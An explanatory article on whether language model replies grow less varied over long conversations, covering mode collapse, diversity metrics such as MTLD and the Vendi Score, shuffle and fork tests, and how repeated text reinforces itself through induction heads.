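# Does a language model's output become less varied as a conversation gets longer?

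## What it means for a conversation to narrow

A conversation with a chat model, a language model trained to answer people in conversation, can run to dozens or hundreds of messages. Researchers have begun to measure whether the model's replies narrow over a long conversation, meaning that their vocabulary shrinks, their ideas become more alike, or they settle into one way of responding. A separate finding, that a model gives many different people nearly the same answer, has had more attention and is easy to confuse with narrowing.

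In an invented example, someone asks a chat model for one idea for a fitness product, and it suggests a water bottle with a sensor that tracks how much its owner drinks. The person keeps asking for another idea. The tenth is a kettlebell with a sensor and a companion app, and the twentieth is a jump rope with the same two additions. Every reply starts with the product name in bold, lists three features and ends with an offer to develop the idea further, and six of them promise to "turn effort into insight". In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) describe a similar risk, that an early idea built on progress tracking may anchor later ideas to sensors and analytics.

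### How a model writes a reply

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds.

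The temperature setting controls how evenly the draw spreads over the candidates. As Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) explain in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, a higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so that less likely tokens come up more often. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 these become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. (The rule is to raise each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescale so that they sum to one.)

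The model retains nothing between messages. Anthropic's developer documentation describes its interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history, including the model's earlier replies, with each request. OpenAI's documentation describes the same procedure for developers who manage a conversation by hand. When a person types "another one, please", the model therefore processes every earlier request and reply, then the new message, before it computes the probability of the first token of its answer.

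Some notation makes this exact. A turn is one message, from the user or from the model. Let r(i,t) be the model's reply at its t-th turn in conversation i, and let u(i,t) be the user's message just before it. The software draws each reply from a distribution

P( r(i,t) | u(i,1), r(i,1), …, u(i,t−1), r(i,t−1), u(i,t) ),

where the bar means "given". The model's earlier replies stand to the right of the bar, and their influence on the next reply is called self-conditioning. It can work in either direction. Nineteen replies with the same layout make a twentieth with that layout more likely. But the history is also the only thing that lets a model avoid repeating itself, since in a fresh chat nothing indicates which joke it told yesterday.

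### Diversity within a conversation and across conversations

Let d(a,b) measure how different two replies a and b are, from 0 if they match to 1 if they have nothing in common. The difference can be in words, meaning or anything else. We can average d in two ways, and each average measures something different.

Diversity within conversation i measures how much its replies differ from each other. It is the average of d( r(i,s), r(i,t) ) over all pairs of turns s and t.

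Diversity across conversations at turn t is the average difference between replies, d(r(i,t), r(j,t)), over all pairs of conversations i and j in which users sent the same messages.

Neither determines the other, as the small examples in the table show. Each letter stands for a reply, and the distance between any two different letters is 1.

| Case | Chat 1 | Chat 2 | Diversity within each chat | Diversity across chats at turns 1, 2, 3 |
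|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same varied sequence | A, B, C | A, B, C | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A different rut in each | A, A, A | B, B, B | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Different starts, common end | A, C, E | B, D, E | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

If two chats both run A, B, C, neither user sees any repetition, and they would discover that the chats match only by comparing them. If one chat runs A, A, A and the other runs B, B, B, each user sees the same reply repeated, but someone who looks at only one reply from each chat sees variety. Deng and colleagues make the same distinction for brainstorming, between the variety of ideas across independent sessions and the variety within a single session.

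To show that a conversation narrowed, a researcher has to find less variety among its later replies than among an equal number of earlier ones. Low diversity within the conversation is also not enough. The chat that runs A, A, A was repetitive from its second reply, so it had no variety to lose.

The last row of the table shows diversity across conversations, measured at successive turns. It falls if separate chats become more alike, and rises if small chance differences in the first replies lead them in different directions. Researchers sometimes report a fall as evidence of narrowing. In one sense it is, but two chats can become more alike without either one repeating itself, as happens in the table.

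### Mode collapse and where it comes from

Researchers use the term "mode collapse" when a model gives nearly the same few answers each time it is asked afresh. The name comes from the mode, the statistical term for the most frequent value. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produce the one about the coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. The same thing happens with character names in machine-written fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites "Elara" as a fingerprint of the Gemma models.

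The best-known measurement comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which put 100 open-ended questions to each of 25 models, 50 times each. It converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Answers drawn at random from the whole pool had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

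Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated questions are too easy a comparison. They looked instead at pairs of answers that address the same question with different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of those pairs also pass 0.8. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, not from repeating the same idea. This doesn't explain all of it, because the original same-question pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The size of the remaining similarity is uncertain because nobody in this dispute has yet collected a matched set of human answers. But the concentration is visible without embeddings. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. They had picked that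 topic because the earlier study used it, and it was one of the least varied of the twelve they tried.

The usual explanation is preference tuning. Developers first train a base model to predict text from an enormous collection. They then fine-tune it on example answers, and after that train it towards the answers that people, or a model of people's ratings, prefer. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters bring a liking for familiar text to this last stage. They model the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

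r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives to it, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters reward an answer for being typical. To estimate α, the experiment in *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of answers, each pair responding to one prompt with equal ratings for correctness. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model as the yardstick and 0.65 with another.

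The effect on the tuned model follows from the standard training objective, which maximises reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Its solution is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp( r_true(x,y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose three jokes are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With γ = 3, a value chosen only for illustration, the tuned model gives them 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Lowering the temperature changes token probabilities in the same way, but here the change applies to whole answers. A slight preference among raters for the familiar is enough to cause this shift, even if they don't agree that the first joke is better.

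Another explanation is that the training objective itself causes the narrowing. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. With β at 0.001, if one answer's reward is only 0.01 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^10, or about 22,000. If the rewards are equal, training leaves that ratio as it was in the base model, so a rare good answer stays rare. The two explanations fit together, since bias among raters produces small differences in reward that the objective then magnifies.

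Preference tuning is not the only stage of training that reduces variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the Olmo 3 models, whose developers publish every intermediate stage, through 15 tasks with 16 answers per prompt. In the version trained to reason before answering, fine-tuning on examples removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning, and preference tuning removed a further 4%. In the version that answers directly, the figures were 38% and 23%. The reasoning version's examples came from just two teacher models, which probably explains its early loss. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards for the model's own attempts, kept 93% of the variety on average. This suggests that real training runs can stop well short of the collapsed optimum in the formula. *Fine-Tuning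 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some fine-tuned models produce more variety than the human data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

### Why mode collapse does not settle what happens by turn 50

All of this evidence concerns diversity across conversations at t = 1, when the prompt is fresh. At the second turn the model faces a different prompt, which now contains the mugged coffee joke and a request for another. Even if tuning has left one strongly preferred answer to that prompt too, it may well be a different joke. A thoroughly collapsed model could tell jokes A, B and C in every chat, and a user who saw only one chat would find it inventive. A base model could open every chat differently and still keep repeating its own first paragraph within each one.

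*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides direct evidence of two separate effects. It measures the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. A branching factor of 12 means the choice is as open as a roll of a fair twelve-sided die. Tuning lowered the branching factor from the outset, by a factor of two to five overall and in extreme cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. But the branching factor also tended to fall as an answer grew longer, even in base models prompted with a string of random characters. To find the cause, the researchers replaced the beginning of the model's output with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own new text. They attribute the decline to self-conditioning, and its starting level and early steepness to tuning.

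That curve may not hold over a fifty-turn conversation, because new information from the user can raise the branching factor. Yang and colleagues also gave models a task and a partial plan, followed by a message about how things were going. News that some event had spoiled part of the plan raised the branching factor, compared with news that all was going as expected, though less so in heavily tuned models. A conversation mixes both influences, since the user keeps adding text that the model didn't write. A user who reports what happened at work that day adds much more new information than one who types "another" forty times. The branching factor also counts choices of the next token within a single answer, and a model with few options at each token may still move to a new idea in its next reply. Finding out whether output narrows between turn 1 and turn 50 therefore requires measuring it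 in conversations.

### When narrowing matters and when consistency is better

Variety matters most obviously to people who are brainstorming. Of roughly 26,000 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues collected from real chats, 15.2% asked for brainstorming or ideas. Someone brainstorming in one long session needs diversity within the conversation, because the twentieth idea is useful only if it differs from the previous nineteen. If a hundred employees of a company each ask for one idea, the company needs diversity across their conversations.

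Repetition affects someone seeking support in a different way. A sentence that acknowledges their grief may be comforting the first time but sound mechanical the sixth. People do seem to find model-written replies worse as a conversation gets longer. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), raters scored model-written replies lower as a dialogue went on and human-written replies slightly higher. The scores covered qualities such as naturalness and keeping to the context, and repetition is only one possible reason for the decline.

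When models run unattended, no one notices a loop or changes the subject. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that many conversations between two models became repetitive.

Often, though, users want similar outputs. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests into eight types by which differences a user would find meaningful. No differences are meaningful when a user asks which Spanish-speaking country is the largest. For a math problem, the method may vary but the answer should not. For a riddle, the creative elements should vary, not just the wording. Wu and colleagues found that model-written programs used a narrower range of algorithms than human-written ones and were more often correct and efficient.

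These studies compare separate answers to one prompt, but the distinction also applies to turns within a conversation. A tutor that changed its mathematical notation at turn 30 would only confuse the student. In the fitness chat, the fixed layout makes the twenty products easier to compare, but including a sensor in every product defeats the purpose of asking for twenty.

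## How variety is measured from turn to turn

The definitions of diversity above work with any distance d(a,b) between two replies, but what a study can find depends on which distance it uses. The twenty replies in the fitness chat share much of their wording and describe twenty different products, but arguably contain only one idea. Counting words, comparing embeddings and sorting ideas could therefore lead to three different conclusions about the same chat.

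### Counting words

The oldest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text, V, divided by the total number of words, N. Distinct-n applies the same ratio to runs of n consecutive words, so the two are identical at n = 1 (Guo, Shang and Clavel, *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*). Both fall as a text gets longer, because every extra word raises N but only a new word raises V. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) notes that psychologists encountered this problem decades ago when studying children with communication disorders, whose ratios dropped simply because they said more.

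The ratio of different words to total words can fall as a conversation gets longer even if the model's habits don't change. Suppose a model's vocabulary grows as 8 times the square root of the number of words it has written. After 400 words it has used 160 different words, a ratio of 0.40. After 10,000 words it has used 800, a ratio of 0.08. Counting new words has the same problem, since the first 400 words contain 160 new ones and the last 400 only 16. A cumulative vocabulary count can never fall, so even if the model kept repeating one sentence, the count would only stop rising.

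Liu and colleagues correct the ratio by dividing V by the number of different words to expect from N random draws:

adjusted score = V / ( M · [1 − ((M−1)/M)^N] ),

where M is the size of the whole vocabulary available. They tested it on sets of 2,000 sentences. It doesn't rescue a single growing conversation. With M at 30,522, a size they used in their experiments, the score in the example still falls from 0.40 to 0.09.

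What does work is to compare windows of equal length. If words 9,601 to 10,000 have the same type-token ratio as words 1 to 400, the vocabulary has not narrowed by this measure. The measure of textual lexical diversity, or MTLD, reverses the procedure and asks how many words it takes for the ratio to drop to 0.72. Each time it does, a new stretch begins. If F is the number of stretches, including a fraction for the unfinished one at the end, then

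MTLD = ½ ( N/F_forward + N/F_backward ),

with one pass from each end of the text. The score is unstable for short texts, and *PSI-Bench* (2026), which applies it to simulated patients in conversations about depression, leaves out any conversation with fewer than 100 patient tokens. Many single chat replies are shorter than that.

Measuring variety in windows also has drawbacks. In *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, Bestgen tested ten measures of word variety on essays by learners of English. Most of the measures that cut texts to a common length were robust to text length, but the ranking of the essays changed with the window size. A short window also misses repetition between distant replies, so if reply 40 copies reply 3, both can still look varied.

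Replies may also get longer or shorter as a chat goes on. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) handles unequal lengths by cutting every text to the length of the shortest. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) keeps each text whole and ranks its diversity score only against those of texts with the same word count, from a reference set of 800,000 stories.

Word entropy has the same weakness. For the reply at turn t, let p(w) be the share of its words that are w. Then

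H(t) = − Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

which is high when a reply spreads its words evenly over a large vocabulary. A reply of 200 words can reach at most log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and one of 50 words at most 5.6. If replies shrink from 200 words to 50, entropy is likely to fall even if the model has stopped repeating itself altogether.

Unlike the measures above, ROUGE-L compares one reply with another. It uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is 2L/(m+n). "Here is a smart water bottle" and "Here is another smart yoga mat" share "here is smart", so they score 6/12, or 0.5. A fixed layout raises the score even when the ideas are new, and a thorough paraphrase of the previous reply can score close to zero.

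### Comparing meanings

Embeddings get around paraphrase. If e_t is the embedding of the reply at turn t, the usual distance between two replies is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Researchers use it in three ways:

- Mean pairwise distance: the average of 1 − cos(e_s, e_t) over all pairs of turns s and t.
- Distance from the first turn: 1 − cos(e_t, e_1).
- Distance from the previous turn: 1 − cos(e_t, e_{t−1}).

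*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies the last two measures to blocks of ten rounds in conversations among models.

The Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, estimates how many different items a collection effectively contains. Put the similarities between n replies in an n-by-n table K, with 1 wherever a reply meets itself. Divide K by n and compute the eigenvalues λ of the result, which are never negative and sum to one. Then

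Vendi Score = exp( − Σ λ ln λ ).

The score runs from 1, when all replies are identical, to n, when no two have anything in common. Two replies with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38, which is the effective number of replies. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) proves that when replies fall into groups with nothing in common, each group contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share of the replies.

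The table shows all four measures for conversations of six replies. As before, each letter is a reply, and any two different letters are at distance 1.

| Conversation | Average distance from first turn | Average distance from previous turn | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, A, B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| A, B, B, B, B, B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| A, B, C, C, C, C | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
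| A, A, A, A, B, C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 2.4 |

The first conversation only alternates between two replies, but it gets the highest possible score for distance from the previous turn. The second repeats its second reply until the end, but it scores just as high for distance from the first turn. Replies become less varied in the third conversation and more varied in the fourth, but both conversations have the same mean pairwise distance and Vendi Score because neither measure depends on the order of the replies. A researcher has to score the first three replies and the last three separately to tell these two conversations apart. The Vendi Score then falls from 3 to 1 in the third conversation and rises from 1 to 3 in the fourth.

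Such disagreements also occur in real data. In the model debates in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), movement from one round to the next shrank while the spread of the proposals grew. A study that reported only one of these results would describe either convergence or growing variety, depending on which result it reported.

Mean pairwise distance is the most common choice, but it rises little once a collection already contains many different ideas. In a large collection of equally common, unrelated ideas, it is 0.50 for two ideas, 0.90 for ten and 0.95 for twenty, while the Vendi Score is 2, 10 and 20. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, recommend against using mean pairwise distance. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, or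 how far apart the topics were, then checked which of 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. The Vendi Score and several others consistently beat mean pairwise distance, though no measure was reliable on all three properties. Performance also depended on the embedding model. The test used single sentences in very large sets, so the results may not apply to twenty long replies in a chat.

A more basic limit is that turns can be similar in meaning for different reasons. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) scores each argument by its similarity to earlier ones and notes that a high score could come from a quotation, a rebuttal, a refinement or a pointless restatement. Embeddings can also miss repetition that is obvious to a reader. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) finds that standard word and embedding measures don't detect when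 a supporter makes the same discourse move turn after turn.

### Counting ideas

The most direct way to find out how many ideas a conversation contains is to sort the replies into categories and count the categories. This count ignores how unevenly the replies are spread. If 17 of 20 product ideas fall into one category and the other three each fall into a separate category, the count is four. Weighting the categories by their shares p, using exp(−Σ p ln p), gives an effective number of 1.8, which describes the list better. This is the Vendi Score with similarity set to 1 within a category and 0 between categories.

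The result depends heavily on the categories. Sorting by type of product gives twenty distinct ideas in the fitness chat, but sorting by how the products work gives only one. Researchers can make the count less arbitrary by coding several features of each idea, as one scheme for product ideas does with three dimensions.

The alternative is to judge whether each pair of replies gives essentially the same answer, group the replies that match, and count the groups. This needs no list of categories, but twenty replies make 190 pairs. The judgements may also conflict. A judge can reasonably decide that a bottle with a sensor is the same idea as a flask with a sensor and an app, and that the flask is the same idea as a coaching app, but that the bottle and the coaching app are different ideas. The number of groups then depends on which replies the judge compares first.

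People find it hard to judge how varied a set of texts is. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people had difficulty judging the diversity of sets of more than ten sentences, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* warns that people tend to confuse diversity with quality. Researchers therefore often automate the judgement. The benchmark NoveltyBench, for example, uses a trained classifier.

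General-purpose language models are a riskier choice, at least for judging quality. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 human-written and 100 model-written stories. People rated the two groups almost equally for creativity, with averages of 3.16 out of 5 for the human-written stories and 3.27 for the model-written ones. A model acting as judge gave every model-written story a 5. Deciding whether two ideas match is a narrower task than rating creativity, but this result is still a good reason to check an automatic judge against human judgments first. The study also found that people did not give higher creativity ratings to stories with more varied words or meanings, so a fall in measured variety does not necessarily mean a fall in quality.

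### Why the supply of new ideas seems to dry up

Even a perfect count of ideas can mislead, because new ideas can become rarer without any change in how the model chooses them. For example, a model with no memory of the conversation might draw each idea at random from ten equally likely categories. The expected number of different categories after N draws is 10 · [1 − (9/10)^N], the same formula that Liu and colleagues use for words. That comes to 4.1 after 5 draws, 6.5 after 10 and 8.8 after 20. The chance that an idea comes from a new category falls from 100% for the first idea to 35% for the eleventh.

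The earlier ideas in this example have no influence on the later ones, but the graph looks the same as it would if they made the model run out of ideas. A flattening curve alone is therefore not evidence of fixation, the tendency of early ideas to constrain later ones.

A model with no memory repeats itself even more when some categories are more likely than others. The chance that two independent draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ q², which *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls the collision probability. With ten equally likely categories, it is 0.10. If one category has a probability of 0.7 and the other nine share the rest equally, it rises to 0.50. A model that had collapsed in this way would give the same kind of answer in half of all pairs of turns, purely because one category is so likely.

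If the draws are independent and the distribution stays the same, turns 41 to 50 are on average exactly as varied as turns 1 to 10. Comparing equal windows therefore helps here too. If variety falls on average from one window to the next, the distribution must have changed, though the comparison can't show what changed it.

### Comparing with human conversation

People also pick up each other's words and sentence structures when they talk, so some narrowing between partners is normal. Even a crude measure of this, the overlap between a message and its reply, is informative. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (2025), a study of dialogue in the small Pythia models, treats some overlap as a necessary sign of conversation.

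Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, measured this convergence in people and models with the same method. They took the first 49% and the last 49% of each conversation and broke the sentences into grammatical rules, such as "a verb phrase can be a verb followed by two noun phrases". For each rule that one speaker used in the last part, they checked whether the other speaker had used it in the first part. They then repeated the check, replacing the other speaker with a random one from a different conversation, who could not have influenced this one. If matches are more common within a conversation than between conversations, the partners have adapted to each other.

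In 650 human telephone conversations, the effect in the regression was 0.228, meaning the odds of a match were about 26% higher within a conversation for a rule of average frequency. For GPT-4o talking to itself, the effect was 0.198, or about 22%. For Llama-3-8B, the effect is 0.505 in the paper's table and 0.364 in its text, both larger than the human figure. The models spoke as 17 characters with different styles of language, paired in every combination, and their conversations were all about what makes a day good. In a second experiment with one pair of characters, the two speakers' grammar grew steadily more alike over successive stretches of 200 words.

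Convergence between partners differs from narrowing, because two speakers can become more alike while each uses as many sentence structures as before. Kandra and colleagues counted only matches with the other speaker, to exclude the effect of a model's own earlier output. They also dropped 12 of the 136 GPT-4o conversations because these ended in repeating patterns. That was sensible for their question, but it removed the conversations in which narrowing was most severe. Their results show that a study of narrowing needs a human baseline, but not how much a single speaker normally narrows.

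Any such baseline should match the model conversations in topic and length. Kong and colleagues built one from Reddit discussions with the same topics and number of tokens as their model conversations. But a Reddit thread may include many people with different experiences, which copies of one model don't have.

### Shuffling the turns

Researchers can also test for a drop in variety using the replies they already have. They measure the drop from early turns to late turns, then shuffle the replies into random order and measure it again, thousands of times. If the real drop is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, it is unlikely to be due to chance ordering. A score for the whole conversation, such as a single Vendi Score, doesn't work for this test because shuffling the replies doesn't change it.

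Short conversations rarely show clearly whether replies become less varied. For example, eight replies might run B, C, D, A, A, A, A, A. The first half has four different replies and the second half has only one, which is the largest drop possible with these replies. But one in 14 random orders would produce the same drop by putting B, C and D in the first half. Researchers therefore need to pool many conversations or use long ones.

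A clear result from a shuffle rules out the memoryless model from the saturation example. It doesn't show whether the language model's own replies caused the change, because a user who asks increasingly narrow questions would produce the same pattern.

### Forking the conversation

A fork test looks at the cause more directly. At turn t the researcher stops the conversation and samples, say, 100 possible next replies with the full history in place. The researcher then sends the same request in a fresh chat and samples 100 more. In the notation used earlier, this compares

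P( r(i,t) | full history, u(i,t) ) with P( r(i,t) | u(i,t) ).

The test is easy to run, since a developer can send the same history as often as needed.

Suppose that at one turn, 10% of pairs fall into the same category without the history and 50% with it. The history has then made the model's next idea much more predictable. If the gap is small at turn 5 and large at turn 40, the effect has grown with the conversation. If both figures are 50%, the cause is ordinary mode collapse. The history can also make the model's ideas more varied. A model that suggests a water bottle in most fresh chats may avoid it once one appears in the history, and spread its answers over several other products.

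A request like "Another one, please" means nothing in a fresh chat, so the researcher has to write it out in full. The researcher also has to compare the 100 replies with the earlier ones, because a model might be highly predictable at each turn and still move to a new idea every time. The user's messages are part of the history too, and if the user said at turn 12 that the product must cost under $30, the replies should become less varied. To isolate self-conditioning, a researcher has to keep the user's messages and change only the model's replies.

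Limiting how much history a model receives can accidentally create something like a fork test. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), models posted on a simulated technology forum and received only the last three turns of each exchange. The study measured how hard the wording of one turn was to predict from another, so lower figures mean more similar style. The figure was 0.272 for neighbouring turns, 0.279 for turns two apart, and 0.287 for turns three or more apart. This levelling-off is consistent with turns resembling each other only while one is in the other's history. But neighbouring turns tend to be more alike in any conversation, and only 13 observations lay beyond three turns. A proper fork test avoids the first problem because it compares replies at the same turn.

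### When the user's topic is what stays the same

When a person spends thirty messages planning a marathon, the replies will be about mileage, pace and rest days. Their embeddings will be close together and their vocabulary will overlap because the model is answering the questions. If the conversation began with small talk and then settled on the marathon, the late replies will also be more alike than the early ones. Every measure of words and meaning described above could then show a fall in variety, and so could a shuffle test.

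To remove the effect of topic from their analysis of debates between models, Ko and Geiping (2026, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*) average the embeddings of all replies on a topic, across models and turns, and subtract this average from each reply's embedding. As a simplified example, suppose two replies have the embeddings (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the first number represents the topic. Their cosine similarity is 0.9. If the topic average is (3, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0 because the replies had only their topic in common. The method requires many conversations on the same topic, and it also removes any habit shared by all those conversations.

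It helps to measure the user as well. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations between people and a model, tracked how far each speaker moved from the opening context. The users moved farther than the model in every condition, so at least in this study, the model did not stay close to the opening context simply because the users did. In one condition, the model also moved closer to the user in later turns.

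Real chat histories raise the opposite problem, because people change the subject. If a session jumps from tax returns to back pain, the replies look varied even if each one opens with the same compliment and closes with the same offer of further help. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) used more than 1.1 million prompts from volunteers' ChatGPT and Gemini histories. They split long sessions wherever the wording of consecutive prompts suggested a new topic, which gave about 395,000 conversations averaging just under three prompts each. By this count, long stretches on a single topic are uncommon.

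## Repeated sentences that make their own repetition likelier

Replies on one topic resemble each other whatever the model wrote earlier, so the effect of its earlier output is easiest to see when researchers control that output completely. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) put the same sentence into a text up to 100 times in a row and measured how likely a model was to write it again. The probability rose as the sentence was repeated. Their model is now outdated. It had 750 million parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia articles, not conversations. But later experiments found the same rise in newer and much larger models.

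### The experiment with repeated sentences

The experiment set out to explain why a model repeats itself under greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. Given the opening of an article about a lunar crater, the model wrote that the South Crater is on the southern edge of the northern highlands. It then wrote the same sentence over and over, although only 0.02% of sentences in the articles it was trained on repeat the one before.

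Take the sentence "I love oranges". Xu and colleagues compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love", then after two complete copies, and so on. Let p_n(l) be the probability of the sentence's l-th token when n complete copies come before it. They tracked three quantities:

- Average token probability, TP_n: the mean of p_n(l) over all tokens in the sentence.
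- Rate of increase, IP_n: the share of tokens for which p_n(l) is higher than p_0(l).
- Winner rate, WR_n: the share of tokens that have risen in this way and are also the most probable choice at their position, so that greedy decoding would pick them.

If "oranges" rises from 1% to 30% while "apples" stands at 40%, it counts towards IP but not towards WR.

The researchers used 1,000 sentences from novels, 1,000 from Wikipedia and 1,000 strings of random tokens. A single copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three sets. With more copies, all three measures kept rising and then levelled off. This is self-reinforcement, in which each repetition of a sentence makes the next more likely.

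Ordinary sentences climbed faster and higher than random strings. When the researchers split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by their initial probability, TP_0, the groups that started higher also reached higher levels. Simple arithmetic accounts for part of this. A model gives each candidate token v a score z_v, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by

P(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_w),

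where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose an earlier copy adds 3 to the logit of the token that would continue the repetition. This multiplies the token's odds by e³, or about 20. A token that started at 20% jumps to 83% and becomes the model's first choice. One that started at 0.1% only reaches 2%, and greedy decoding still passes over it.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so it produces high-probability sentences, the kind that repetition reinforces most. Sampling helps because it produces less probable sentences and because an occasional unlikely token interrupts the repetition.

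Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the curves to 200 copies and to eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probability of a typical token rose steeply over the first few copies and then, in most of the models, kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, it was 99.75% in the model with the weakest effect, while in the model with the strongest effect, all other tokens combined had a probability of about one in 66 million.

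Small increases in a token's probability near 100% matter because a loop continues only if every token repeats. The probability of repeating the whole sentence once more is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a sentence of 20 tokens at 99% each, that is 82%, and the probability of ten more copies in a row is 13%. At 99.99% per token, the probability of ten more copies is 98%.

### One repeated word is enough

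Ordinary conversations rarely repeat a sentence ten times, but they often repeat words in the same places. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest repetition that still has an effect. They tested two families of base models, OPT (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). Ten copies of a sentence sharply raised its probability in every model. When the sentence was "Answer is A", the probability of "A" in the smallest LLaMA model rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Even random strings reached a probability close to 1, which had not happened in the earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues. Yan and colleagues suggest that model size and the amount of training text explain the difference.

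They then kept a few tokens of each sentence in place and replaced the rest with new random ones, as in "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". Even one constant token triggered self-reinforcement. When two neighbouring tokens stayed constant, their probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions. It rose to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, and the number of tokens in between made little difference. Larger models showed stronger reinforcement, especially between separated tokens.

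A similar effect could explain why a layout becomes fixed after a few replies. In the fitness chat, each reply opens with a product name in bold and then gives three features, so the same markers recur while the text between them changes. The figures of 0.2 and 0.4 don't apply here, though, because random filler gives a model almost nothing else to predict from, whereas a real reply also has to fit what the user asked.

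### How a model copies

The best-known mechanism for this kind of copying is the induction head. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, components that bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) illustrates this with the string "a b c d e c d e c d e", where the expected next token is "c". The copying takes two layers:

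1. In an earlier layer, a different head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The second and third "c" in the string both get the record "comes after e".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "e" searches for positions with the record "comes after e" and finds those two.
3. It copies the token at those positions by raising the logit of "c".

Once the model has written "c", it runs the same search for "c" and finds "d". Each further repetition adds another match, which fits the rising curves. Yan and colleagues also found evidence that each token carries a record of the one before it. When they prevented every token in the largest LLaMA model from attending to the token just before it, reinforcement between neighbouring tokens fell to about a tenth of its original strength.

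Models learn to copy because copying usually predicts human text well. In a Wikipedia collection of 5.7 billion tokens, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model that couldn't copy would lose track of a character's surname or a variable in a program, and would have trouble learning from examples in the prompt. According to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), earlier research showed that induction heads emerge abruptly early in training, and that disabling them removes most of a model's ability to learn from such examples.

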